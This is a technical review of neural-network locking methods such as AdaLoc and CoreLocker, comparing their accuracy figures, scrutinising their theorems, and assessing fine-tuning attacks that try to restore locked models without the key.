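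AdaLoc loses 3 points on CIFAR-10 but gains 1.5 on CIFAR-100, which is odd because CIFAR-100 has similar photographs and ten times as many classes. A possible reason is that the networks started from different weights. The CIFAR-100 figures in the update test, 88.88% and 87.35%, are identical to those in the main test, where the network started from ImageNet weights. If the CIFAR-10 network really started from weights trained on digits, 95% of those weights stayed frozen during the update. Key-only updates would then lose more accuracy the further the new task is from the old one, as one would expect.

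For language, Wang and colleagues used BERT and two later models based on it, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The tasks were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), TweetEval (the sentiment of social media posts) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The accuracies were, in per cent:

| Task and model | All weights | Largest 5% (AdaLoc) | 5% drawn from the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
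| SST-2, RoBERTa | 91.74 | 90.71 | 91.28 |
| SST-2, BERT | 92.66 | 90.56 | 91.97 |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 94.61 | 92.89 | 92.66 |
| TweetEval, RoBERTa | 73.50 | 67.45 | 72.30 |
| TweetEval, BERT | 72.80 | 71.20 | 73.55 |
| TweetEval, DeBERTa | 74.50 | 66.20 | 66.95 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 60.81 | 62.21 | 62.84 |
| QNLI, BERT | 61.38 | 62.68 | 62.80 |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 60.61 | 61.65 | 61.50 |

AdaLoc did worse than full fine-tuning in all six tests on SST-2 and TweetEval, so Wang and colleagues are generous in calling the language results on par. The gap was 1 to 2 points on SST-2, but on TweetEval it reached 6 points for RoBERTa and 8 for DeBERTa.

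AdaLoc beat full fine-tuning only on QNLI, where the fine-tuning baseline looks wrong. Full fine-tuning reached only about 61%, and guessing scores 50% because half the sentences in QNLI contain the answer. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues report 91.31% for BERT-base and 92.18% for the larger version of BERT. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.59% for a newer version of DeBERTa. A shortfall of 30 points suggests a mistake in the set-up. The SST-2 figures look normal, and SST-2 has one text per example whereas QNLI has two, so the program may have given the models only the question or only the sentence. Whatever the cause, a lead of 1.0 to 1.4 points over a faulty baseline is almost no evidence about key-only updates.

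In the right-hand column, drawing 5% from the top 15% did better than taking the top 5% in seven of the nine language tests, which is also some evidence against the idea that the largest neurons are the best ones to train. Some of this may be chance. For DeBERTa on TweetEval, drawing from the top 10% gave 57.55%, well below the result for either the top 5% or the top 15%, which suggests that accuracy varies a lot from run to run. There are no language results for neurons drawn from the whole network or for the smallest ones.

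### Where the protection comes from

In the update test, AdaLoc's accuracy without the key was at chance level: 10.01% on Fashion-MNIST, 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.02% on CIFAR-100. The other three locks allowed accuracies between 76% and 93% without the key. The lowest of these, 76.26% on CIFAR-100, was for CoreLocker, which locks a model in the same way as AdaLoc but excludes the first and last layers.

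Before any update, the two locks are about equally strong. Without the key, the Vision Transformer scored 1.2% on CIFAR-100 with AdaLoc and 1.4% with CoreLocker, and BERT scored 25.3% on news articles with both. Their initial strength therefore cannot explain a 75-point gap on CIFAR-100.

The gap comes from the order of the steps. With CoreLocker, Wang and colleagues trained the locked network and tested the result as it was. With AdaLoc, they trained the key weights and then removed them again before measuring the accuracy without the key. Adding the option of unlocking a CoreLocker model for the update and locking it again gives three procedures, which compare like this on CIFAR-100:

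| Procedure | Accuracy without the key | What users have to download |
|---|---|---|
| Train the locked model in full and release it as it is (CoreLocker in the update test) | 76.26% | The whole model |
| Unlock, train in full, lock again | About 1%, judging by CoreLocker's results on other networks | The whole model and a new key |
| Unlock, train only the key, lock again (AdaLoc) | 1.02% | A new key |

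Putting the zeros back after training keeps outsiders at chance level with either update rule. The advantage of key-only training is the smaller download, which is useful but much less significant than the difference between 76% and 1% suggests.

AdaLoc also doesn't make the locked file resistant to training. Fine-tuning all its weights on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-100 pictures, as in the CoreLocker test, would probably also give an accuracy of around 76%, because the two locked networks are so similar. Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks on AdaLoc's locked models, but gave the attackers at most 20% of the data.

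AdaLoc also cannot stop an authorised user from training the unlocked model in full and saving a copy that works for anyone.

### Small weights or large ones

To justify choosing the largest weights, Wang and colleagues plotted a network before and after fine-tuning on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They say in the text that neurons with higher ℓ1-norms also changed more, but in the caption they describe the plots as comparing the ℓ1-norms of the original and fine-tuned networks. These norms would be close whichever weights had changed, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights near their old values.

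Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues found nearly the opposite for single weights. They fine-tuned BERT-base on a grammar task and a large Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, and recorded the gradient for every weight. Large gradients mostly belonged to small weights, except in the last layer. The pattern was stronger in a large Vision Transformer than in a tiny one, and weaker when they trained from scratch. They attribute it to the large weights holding what the network learned in its original training, while a big network has many small weights available for a new task.

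They then fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 three times, training only the smallest weights, only the largest, or a random selection, with the same share of the weights each time. Training the smallest weights gave the best accuracy and training the largest gave the worst, the reverse of the order in Wang and colleagues' image tests.

Differences in method may explain much of this conflict. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues chose single weights, whereas AdaLoc seems to choose whole filters or neurons, which include small weights. Their method also reselects the smallest weights from time to time, while AdaLoc's positions stay fixed. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues also say that small weights typically need a higher learning rate. In a related test, the rate they used for small weights made training fail when applied to the weights with the largest gradients. If Wang and colleagues used one learning rate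 for every selection, they may have put the smallest weights at a disadvantage.

Training only small weights can also help an updated model keep its old skills. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and then on flowers, and tested it on CIFAR-10 again with its old last layer. Accuracy fell from 97.72% to 29.59% after full fine-tuning, but from 96.32% to 83.77% when they trained only small weights. AdaLoc trains the strongest filters, on which the old skill probably depends most. Its old key can restore the previous version, but an owner who wants one model for both tasks may lose some of the old accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the new task.

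### Principal weights

Liu, Pang and colleagues offer a compromise between these views. They also found that choosing the largest weights works poorly for fine-tuning large language models, but it works very well when the choice is based on a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix, which keeps only the matrix's strongest patterns. They select the positions of the largest 5% of entries in the approximation and call them the principal weights.

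For example, consider the matrix

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The largest weight is 4, but the strongest pattern is the block of four 3s, whose strength (singular value) is 6, while the single weight's is 4. The best approximation with one pattern keeps the 3s and replaces the 4 with zero, so the 3s are the principal weights.

Liu, Pang and colleagues used this selection to train 5% of the weights in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta. The model averaged 87.88% on commonsense questions and 81.78% on arithmetic, compared with 86.64% and 80.18% for full fine-tuning. In a comparison on school mathematics problems with three models and four runs each, training the principal weights clearly worked better than training the largest weights, the weights with the largest gradients or a random selection.

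The principal weights also matter for a model's existing knowledge. Liu, Pang and colleagues added a little random noise to selected weights of LLaMA-2-7B and had it complete a sentence about which country Madrid is in. The probability of "Spain" fell to zero as they added noise to more of the principal weights. Adding noise to other selections of weights, including the largest ones, hardly changed it.

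This supports AdaLoc's basic idea, since the same 5% of the weights turned out to be both vital to the model and good for training. It does not support picking them by size alone. The noise test is limited because the same amount of noise changes a large weight by a smaller percentage, whereas a lock that sets the weight to zero does far more damage. An owner could try principal weights as a key, because finding them takes no data. But Liu, Pang and colleagues change which weights they select during training, so the results do not show how well a fixed set would work.

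More recent work on training only a few weights has mostly moved further from AdaLoc's rule. *Super-Tuning* (2026) uses a baseline that selects the smallest weights without using data, and mentions GalloP, a method that selects small weights with large gradients.

### Reinforcement learning changes other weights

All the methods so far use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good answers of their own. Several groups have counted how many weights stay the same in each case:

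| Work | Supervised or similar training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6–15% unchanged | 68.5–96% unchanged |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–18.8% unchanged | 36–92% unchanged |
| *PRISM* | Under 10% unchanged | Over 93% unchanged |
| *How and Why LLMs Generalize* | About 2% unchanged | About 2% unchanged |

The counts come from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *PRISM* (2026) and *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025). They differ partly because they use different cutoffs for the smallest change included. *PRISM*, for instance, ignores changes below 1%. Its first figure is for a long extra round of training before the reinforcement learning.

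Rounding also hides many changes. Developers often store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart near 1 but 0.00006 apart near 0.01, so adding 0.001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but not a stored weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparently unchanged weights did change when they raised the learning rate. They still conclude that training favours certain parts of the network, because separate training runs from the same model changed many of the same weights.

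An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues gives some support for key-only updates. They trained all of a model's weights, noted which ones had changed, and repeated the training with the rest frozen. The second model scored slightly higher on a set of mathematics problems, at 72.2% compared with 69.8%. But they needed a full training run to find these weights, while an AdaLoc owner has to choose the key before updating the model.

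Zhu and colleagues chose which weights to train beforehand, and their results count against choosing large ones. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. When they trained only the top half of the principal weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model, it learned the slowest and ended up clearly less accurate. Training the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, came close to matching full training. A key of principal weights might therefore work for supervised updates but fail for reinforcement learning, while a set containing 70% of the weights would be too large to be useful as a key.

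The right choice may differ between runs. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that models trained separately for the same task change in similar directions with supervised training, but not with reinforcement learning. It also found that reinforcement learning changes more and more weights as training continues.

In reinforcement learning, an owner could also keep downloads small by training the whole model and sending only the values that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stay the same between consecutive weight transfers during training, even though nearly every weight changes slightly at 32-bit precision. The saving would be smaller over a complete training run, because the changes add up.

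### Separating the lock from the update

An owner can train weights other than the ones that lock the model. The lock only requires secret values at the positions with zeros, and a user's program can overwrite an ordinary weight as easily as a zero. In the six-weight example, the owner could keep positions 2 and 5 as the lock, train the small weights at positions 1 and 3, and send users the values for all four without changing the locked file.

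*LoREnc* already does something similar with its adapters. If the lock used 5% of the weights and the update used another 5%, the download would be about twice as big, and the owner would also have to send the new positions. In return, the owner could train whichever weights suit the task, choose different ones for the next update, or add more if 5% was too few.

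## What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues tested their locks on a limited number of networks. To show that the methods work in general, they also give proofs of four theorems in the *CoreLocker* paper and five in the AdaLoc paper. The theorems are meant to support two claims, that a model is useless without its key and that training only the key works about as well as training every weight. Some of the mathematics is correct, but it doesn't establish either claim. In several places, Wang and colleagues need to show that a quantity is large but show only that it cannot exceed some limit.

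### Treating trained weights as random

Much of the method comes from research on pruning. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning*, Qian and Klabjan (2021) proved that deleting some of the smallest weights from a wide network will almost certainly change its output by no more than a chosen amount ε. In one case the theorem covers, the number of weights deleted from each inner layer is only the square root of the layer's total, or 1,000 out of a million.

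They treat the weights as independent random numbers. They say this is for simplicity and admit that the weights of many trained networks don't fit the uniform distribution they use. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption in *CoreLocker*, arguing that training leaves the weights with roughly their initial distribution.

Even if that is true, it doesn't make the weights independent. A network with independent random weights would have learned nothing and would score at chance level even without a lock. Training gives a network its skill by making its weights depend on one another, and the proofs leave this out.

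Justifying a lock also requires proving a large lower limit on how much the output changes, whereas justifying pruning requires a small upper limit. The tools Qian and Klabjan use mostly give upper limits.

### The variance bound

The first theorem is almost the same in both papers. It concerns a fully connected network with *L* layers of *N* neurons each, in which every neuron uses all the outputs of the previous layer. In layer *i*, the weights have mean zero and variance *v*ᵢ, and the biases have mean zero and variance *u*ᵢ.

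For a fixed input *x*, each neuron in the first layer computes a sum with variance

*v*₁‖*x*‖² + *u*₁,

where ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squared input values. Across *N* neurons this comes to *N*(*v*₁‖*x*‖² + *u*₁). A ReLU can only shrink a number or leave it alone, so it doesn't add to the total. Repeating the step for every layer gives

Var(output) ≤ ‖*x*‖² · (*Nv*₁)(*Nv*₂)…(*Nv*_L) + terms for the biases.

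The printed proof assumes that a ReLU's output is never greater than its input, which is false for negative inputs. The result still holds for ReLU networks if one tracks the average squared size of the output, which is never smaller than the variance.

Locking reduces each *v*ᵢ. If the owner zeroes the fraction α of a layer's weights with the largest magnitudes, the sum of the squared weights falls by at least that fraction, since large weights contribute more than average. In the revised AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that locking multiplies the output variance by at most (1 − α)^*L*. This is correct for the first term of the bound, but locking doesn't shrink the last layer's bias term.

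How strong this is depends on the number of layers and on how unequal the weights are. If they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the largest 5% account for about 28% of the sum of squares, which leaves 72% per layer. For α = 0.05, the first term is multiplied by:

| Layers | Guaranteed for any distribution | With Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| 152 | 0.0004 | 2.5 × 10⁻²² |

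The figures in the middle column also apply to weights removed at random, since a random 5% of the weights holds 5% of the sum of squares on average. But random removal did far less harm in the *CoreLocker* tests. For the ResNet-164, the factor is 0.95¹⁶⁴, or about 0.0002, yet the network was still 85% accurate on CIFAR-10 after losing a random 5% of its weights. The ResNet-164 has normalisation layers, which undo much of the shrinking. It therefore falls outside the theorem, like most of the networks in both papers.

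The MNIST networks are fully connected, so they fit the theorem better. When Wang and colleagues removed the largest 0.002% of the weights from a network with 12 hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, its accuracy dropped to 10%. They call this consistent with the theorem. But this removal lowers the guaranteed limit by only about 0.03%, or by about 0.5% if the weights are Gaussian. Something other than the loss of variance must have caused the drop in accuracy, unless the few removed weights were enormous.

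### Small outputs are not equal outputs

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions. Scores of (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and (0.02, 0.005, −0.01) both mean class 1, although the variance of the second set is 10,000 times smaller. Halving every weight in a 19-layer ReLU network without biases would divide the output variance by 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, without changing any prediction.

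The variance in the theorem is also the wrong kind. The input *x* is fixed and the weights are random, so the variance describes how much the output for one picture would differ between networks. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) describes random networks this way, as a distribution over functions. A lock has to make one particular network give the same answer to different pictures. If an owner set all the weights to zero and drew the last layer's biases at random, the variance over networks could be large, but each network would be useless because it would give the same answer to every picture.

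Researchers who study random networks keep the two things apart. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) follows both the size of the signal for one input and the correlation between the signals for two inputs, and finds that the size settles down much faster. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) defines the correlation as

*c* = *q*₁₂ / √(*q*₁₁*q*₂₂),

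where *q*₁₁ and *q*₂₂ are the average squared sizes of the two signals and *q*₁₂ is the average of their product. If *q*₁₁ = *q*₂₂ = 4 and *q*₁₂ = 2, then *c* = 0.5. Shrinking all three numbers a hundredfold still gives 0.5, so the network can tell the two inputs apart as well as before.

Biases can change this, because if the signal shrinks and the biases don't, the biases eventually determine the answer. Adding biases of (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) to the small scores (0.02, 0.005, −0.01) gives (0.12, 0.205, −0.31), so the network now picks class 2, and it will do so for nearly every picture. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes the same effect in deep random networks, where strong biases pull different inputs towards a common value.

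This suggests a better proof, at least for random networks. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) gives the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two similar inputs. For ReLUs, this factor is *Nv*/2. A common initialisation sets *Nv* to 2, which makes the factor 1 and preserves the distance. Removing the largest 5% of Gaussian weights lowers *Nv* to 1.44 and the factor to 0.72. After 19 layers, only 0.002 of the squared distance is left, while the biases keep the signal itself from shrinking to zero. Almost all pictures would then get the same answer. Wang and colleagues make a similar point informally, saying that the outputs converge towards the last layer's biases. But neither their argument nor their theorem compares the size of the biases with that of the remaining signal.

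### How much the lock changes the output

CoreLocker's second theorem is meant to provide a minimum for the damage. Let *y*\* be a layer's output in the original network and *y* its output in the locked one. Wang and colleagues define a quantity *G* by running the locked layer twice, once on the signal from the locked network and once on the signal from the original, and measuring the distance between the two results. They then state that

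‖*y* − *y*\*‖ ≥ *G*,

and that, in layer *m*, *G* is at least μ with a probability of at most *N*^(*m*−1)(*DC*)^*m*/μ. Here *D* is the largest number of weights removed from any layer, *C* is a limit on their size, and μ is any positive number.

A lock needs a high probability that the change is large, but the words "at most" make this result an upper limit on that probability, so it can't show that the lock works. The limit would hold even if *G* were always zero. It comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average but can't show that it is ever large.

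The theorem's upper limit on the probability is also usually too high to be informative. With 1,000 neurons per layer, 50 weights removed from each and *C* = 0.1, the numerator for the third layer is 1,000² × 5³, or 125 million. For any μ below that, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't constrain the probability.

*G* is also exactly zero in the first layer that the owner alters, because up to that point both networks carry the same signal. In later layers, the inequality ‖*y* − *y*\*‖ ≥ *G* can fail. Here is a small example with two neighbouring locked layers:

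1. In the original network, neuron *a* outputs 2 and neuron *b* outputs 1. The lock removes *a*'s largest weight, and *a* now outputs 0.5.
2. A neuron in the next layer multiplies *a* by −1 and *b* by 1.5, and receives another 3 from neurons that the lock doesn't affect. It originally outputs −2 + 1.5 + 3 = 2.5.
3. The lock removes this neuron's largest weight too, the 1.5. It now outputs −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, so its output hasn't changed.
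4. To find *G*, we feed the original signal into the locked neuron, which gives −2 + 3 = 1. *G* is therefore 1.5, although the real change is zero.

The proof misses such cases because it assumes that when a layer's inputs go down, its outputs go down too. That is false if some of its weights are negative. Wang and colleagues mention that removed weights can cancel out, but say this is rare in practice. They are probably right about whole networks, but then the evidence is the measured drop in accuracy, not the theorem.

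The third theorem gives an upper limit on the change for fully connected networks, and the fourth does the same for networks with filters. The limit has the form

‖*y* − *y*\*‖ ≤ *G* + μλ^(*m*−1)‖*x*‖

for ReLUs, where λ is greater than √*N*. With 1,000 neurons per layer, λ is at least 31.6, so for the twelfth layer the second term is more than 10¹⁶ times μ‖*x*‖. Wang and colleagues take the high limit as a sign that the change is significant. But a high ceiling is compatible with a tiny change.

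They also point out that adding a layer to the MNIST networks lowered accuracy about as much as adding 1,000 neurons to every layer, and that depth appears as an exponent in these limits. This trend agrees with the formulas, but the formulas rule out almost nothing, so many other trends would agree with them too. A large change in the scores also need not change the network's answers. For example, multiplying every score by ten leaves the same answer with the highest score.

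### How far a key-only update may stray

AdaLoc's other theorems compare a network updated by full fine-tuning with one updated by training only the key. If the two networks' weights are close enough, their outputs must be close too. This reasoning is sound in principle, and the two-layer case shows why.

Call the fully fine-tuned weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, the key-only weights *V*₁ and *V*₂, and the ReLU *f*. The outputs are *W*₂*f*(*W*₁*x*) and *V*₂*f*(*V*₁*x*), and the difference between them splits into two parts:

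(*V*₂ − *W*₂)*f*(*V*₁*x*) + *W*₂(*f*(*V*₁*x*) − *f*(*W*₁*x*)).

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Suppose that each of the four matrices has a spectral norm of at most *B* and that *x* has length at most 1. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the spectral norms of *V*₁ − *W*₁ and *V*₂ − *W*₂. The first part is then at most *d*₂*B* long and the second at most *Bd*₁, so the outputs differ by at most *B*(*d*₁ + *d*₂). If *B* = 2 and *d*₁ = *d*₂ = 0.01, they differ by at most 0.04.

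Each further layer adds another factor of *B*. To keep the outputs of an *L*-layer network within ε of each other, it is enough that

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_L ≤ ε / *B*^(*L*−1).

The two networks then predict the same class if the winning class leads every other by more than √2ε (about 1.4ε). If the lead is smaller, they may disagree.

The limit is extremely sensitive to *B*. For 16 layers and ε = 1, it allows these distances:

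| Largest spectral norm | Allowed sum of distances |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | 0.00003 |
| 2.8 | 0.0000002 |

Wang and colleagues say that the norms are often at most 1 because the weights have a small variance. This is hard to reconcile with the *CoreLocker* paper, which gives the initialisation with *Nv* = 2 as an example and argues that training roughly preserves the distribution. A large square weight matrix initialised this way has a spectral norm of about 2.8. If trained layers have similar norms, practically no update meets the condition.

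A norm below 1 creates the opposite problem. With *B* = 0.9, sixteen layers shrink any input to a length of at most 0.19, so the outputs of two such networks can never differ by more than 0.37. The locked model is therefore within a tolerance of 1, as is any other such network, whatever its weights are. An owner could learn something from the condition only if the tolerance were much smaller.

The first version of the AdaLoc paper has a different threshold, which for ReLUs and inputs of length 1 is ε/*B*^*L* − *B*. The subtracted *B* comes from a mistake at the end of the proof, which uses the length of the input in place of the distance between the two networks' inputs. That distance is zero because both networks receive the same picture. With *B* = 2 and ε = 1, the threshold is about −2, so even two identical networks would fail.

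### The measured distance

Wang and colleagues also tested the condition on VGG-16 and VGG-19 with four image datasets. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the distance between the key-only and fully fine-tuned weights was 0.51, and the threshold was 0.96. Across all tests, the distance was 50–90% of the threshold, and accuracy stayed within 2% of full fine-tuning. They conclude that the bound is safe without being too conservative.

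This comparison uses constants estimated from averages over the network, but the theorem needs a bound *B* that no layer's norm exceeds. Small errors in *B* matter. With 16 layers and a tolerance of 1, raising *B* from 1.00 to 1.05 cuts the allowed distance from 1 to 0.48, which is less than the measured distance of 0.51.

They also measured the total distance, the square root of the sum of all squared differences, while the proof limits the sum of the layers' distances. If each of 16 layers differs by 0.1, the sum is 1.6 but the total is 0.4. With *L* layers, the sum can be up to √*L* times the total, or four times for 16 layers. A total of 0.51 could therefore mean a sum of 2.04, more than twice the threshold. The sum could also be much smaller, because a layer's spectral norm is often well below the square root of its summed squares. The test doesn't show whether the sum is below the threshold,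 but an owner could find out by computing the spectral norm for each layer.

Another theorem in the first version relaxes the condition further, requiring only that the standard deviation of the differences between individual weights stay below the same threshold. The proof divides the threshold by a number that grows with √*d*, where *d* is the number of weights, but the theorem omits this division. In a network with 10 million weights, differences with a standard deviation of 0.96 add up to a total distance of about 3,000.

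### Frozen weights do contribute

In the revised version, Wang and colleagues say that the frozen weights contribute exactly zero to the distance. This is true of the distance from the original network, but the theorem concerns the distance from the fully fine-tuned network, where those weights have changed.

In the six-weight example, the original weights are (0.3, −1.2, 0.1, 0.8, 2.0, −0.4) and the key covers positions 2 and 5. Suppose the two kinds of training give:

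| | 1 | 2 (key) | 3 | 4 | 5 (key) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.35 | −1.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.2 | −0.45 |
| Key-only update | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

Each of the four frozen weights is off by 0.05, so the distance over those weights alone is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. Including the key weights, which differ by 0.1 each, brings the total to about 0.17. Elsewhere in the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues do the opposite and compute the distance from the frozen weights alone. That would be right only if both kinds of training gave the key weights the same final values.

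In a real network, the frozen weights probably matter a good deal because there are so many of them. If full fine-tuning moves 10 million frozen weights by 0.001 each, they contribute a distance of 3.2, over three times the threshold of 0.96. The first version's justification for the condition, that fine-tuning generally causes "only minor shifts in most weights", is therefore insufficient.

### Which gradients the last theorems cover

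The final two theorems are meant to show why the frozen weights would hardly have changed even if they had not been frozen. They use the same argument, one for fully connected networks and the other for convolutional networks.

Suppose neuron *j* outputs *y*ⱼ and passes it to neuron *i* in the next layer. The gradient for the weight between them is

δᵢ · *y*ⱼ,

where δᵢ is the error signal that comes back to neuron *i*. In the first version, Wang and colleagues claim that a neuron with a smaller ℓ1-norm has a smaller output, and that its outgoing weights therefore always get smaller gradients.

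Two neurons that both receive the inputs (1, 1) are enough to refute this claim. The first has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so its ℓ1-norm is 1 and it outputs 1. The second has weights of 2 and −2, so its ℓ1-norm is 4, but the inputs cancel and it outputs 0. The neuron with the smaller norm has the larger gradient. The claim also doesn't account for the sign of δᵢ, which reverses the order when it is negative.

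The revised version replaces this ordering with upper bounds, which can be proved. A neuron's output can't exceed its ℓ1-norm times its largest input, so

|gradient| ≤ |δᵢ| · (ℓ1-norm of neuron *j*) · (largest input to neuron *j*).

In the example, the gradient limits are |δᵢ| for the first neuron and 4|δᵢ| for the second. Both limits hold, even though the second neuron's gradient is zero. A smaller limit for small neurons makes large gradients less likely there, but it doesn't show which neurons have larger gradients.

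The bound applies to a neuron's outgoing weights, not to the incoming weights that make up its norm. If the key consists of whole filters, the bound covers most of the frozen weights, because they carry the outputs of filters outside the key. It doesn't cover the first layer, whose inputs are pixels. If the key consists of single large weights, the bound is no reason to expect larger gradients for them than for the small weights beside them. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues found that large gradients mostly belong to small weights.

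The distance a weight moves also depends on the whole of training, not just the gradient at one moment. Many small steps in one direction can take a weight further than a few large steps that cancel out. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as the rest.

The first version concludes from these theorems that AdaLoc "always delivers performance fully comparable to full fine-tuning". Its own results on TweetEval contradict this, with AdaLoc scoring up to 8 points lower than full fine-tuning.

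### Proved, measured and assumed

| Claim | Proved | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock shrinks the output | The upper limit on the variance falls, apart from the last bias term, if the weights are random and independent | Not reported | Trained weights behave like random ones |
| The locked model is useless | A network with constant output scores 1/*K* on balanced classes | Accuracy near chance after removing 5% | Low variance makes the output constant |
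| A key-only update matches full fine-tuning | Outputs stay within ε if the layers' distances add up to at most ε/*B*^(*L*−1) | Total distances for two VGG networks, and accuracy | Spectral norms are at most about 1 |
| Frozen weights would hardly have moved | Gradients of outgoing weights have an upper limit | Plots of weight changes | Low limits on gradients mean little movement over a whole training run |

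An owner can check the second and third claims without a theorem by running the locked and updated models on test pictures. A proof would be more useful against attackers, because nobody can test every method they might try. None of the nine theorems covers an attacker who trains the locked model.

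## Restoring a locked model without the key

An attacker without the key can try to repair a stolen copy of a locked model in three ways:

- Fine-tune the copy on whatever labelled data is available.
- Look for weights that seem out of place, and delete them or limit their size.
- Search for the key, or for other values that would do the same job.

Researchers who propose a lock usually test some of these attacks themselves, and call the lock robust if the attacked model's accuracy stays well below the original's. But an attacker with labelled data could instead train a new network. The stolen copy is only worth having if it gives better accuracy than the new network, or the same accuracy for less work.

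### Fine-tuning on a small sample

The published tests use different amounts of data. These are the CIFAR-10 results, sorted by the number of labelled pictures the attacker had:

| Lock | Labelled pictures | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | 100 | 12.6–18.6 |
| Shuffled inputs | 500 | 30.5–34.4 |
| Shuffled inputs | 1,000 | 40.2–46.5 |
| AdvParams | 1,000 | 43.8 |
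| CoreLocker | 2,500 | 25–27 |
| CoreLocker | 5,000 | 34–40 |
| NNSplitter | 5,000 | 48.8 |
| Deep-Lock | 5,000 | about 10 |
| HPNN | 5,000 | 78.5 |
| AdaLoc | up to 10,000 | 26.6 |

For CoreLocker, Wang and colleagues report that the attacker regained 15 to 17 percentage points of accuracy with 5% of the training data and 24 to 30 points with 10%. The table adds these gains to the locked networks' 10% accuracy. For AdaLoc, Wang and colleagues also report 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, again with up to 20% of the data.

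*Deep-Lock* cites attack results to show that HPNN, a rival lock, is weak. An attacker with 10% of the training data restored HPNN models to 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST. The same amount of data did not raise a Deep-Lock model's accuracy above chance.

Xue and colleagues gave their attacker a tenth of the test set and measured accuracy on the other nine tenths. The attack restored AdvParams models to 51.14% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 43.80% on CIFAR-10 and 61.66% on the GTSRB traffic signs. They call AdvParams robust to this attack, but they stopped it after 100 passes through the data, when accuracy was still rising. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy had risen from 44.02% to 51.14% in the last ten passes.

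The test on shuffled inputs also used a weak attack. AprilPyone and Kiya had the attacker make up a new key and fine-tune the network on pictures shuffled with it. Fine-tuning on 100 pictures lowered the score of the network with 2 × 2 blocks to 18.59%, from 25.84% with a wrong key before the attack. Fine-tuning on 500 pictures brought it to 34.44%, but the network had scored 34.39% on unshuffled pictures without any fine-tuning.

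How easily a locked network can be restored depends partly on which layers the owner changed. When Zhou and colleagues locked VGG-11 networks through the first layer alone, fine-tuning on 10% of the training data easily undid the damage. A network whose normalisation layers they had reset recovered to 59.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.75% for one locked with NNSplitter, which spreads its changes over many layers. The placement of the changes may also help explain why the GTSRB network recovered best in Xue and colleagues' test, since it was the AlexNet in which only changes to the first layer did much harm.

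### Training without the stolen copy

In these tests, Wang et al., Xue et al. and Zhou et al. compare the attacker's accuracy with the original model's. It would be more useful to compare it with the accuracy of the same network trained from random weights on the same pictures. Research on coresets, which are small samples chosen to represent a whole dataset, provides a rough substitute for that comparison.

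Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, list accuracies for training on random parts of CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the labels were wrong. *SubZeroCore* (2025) gives results for VGG-16 networks that started from random weights. A selection method called Glister chose their training pictures. The accuracies were, in per cent:

| Labelled pictures | Random sample, some labels wrong | VGG-16, sample chosen by Glister |
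|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.6 | 18.9 |
| 2,500 | 57.2 | 44.0 |
| 5,000 | 67.8 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

With 10,000 pictures, training from scratch gives 78–80% accuracy, about three times the 26.6% reached by the attack on AdaLoc. The attacks on CoreLocker also did worse than training from scratch, by about 17 to 32 percentage points with 2,500 pictures and 14 to 34 with 5,000. These gaps are approximate because the networks and training settings differ, but the AdaLoc gap is too large for those differences to matter.

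This result could mean that the locked copy is a bad starting point for fine-tuning, which is what an owner wants. Fine-tuning hardly changes the zeros in these files, so the network has to learn with part of it missing. The result could also mean that the attack was badly run, with too few training steps or an unsuitable learning rate.

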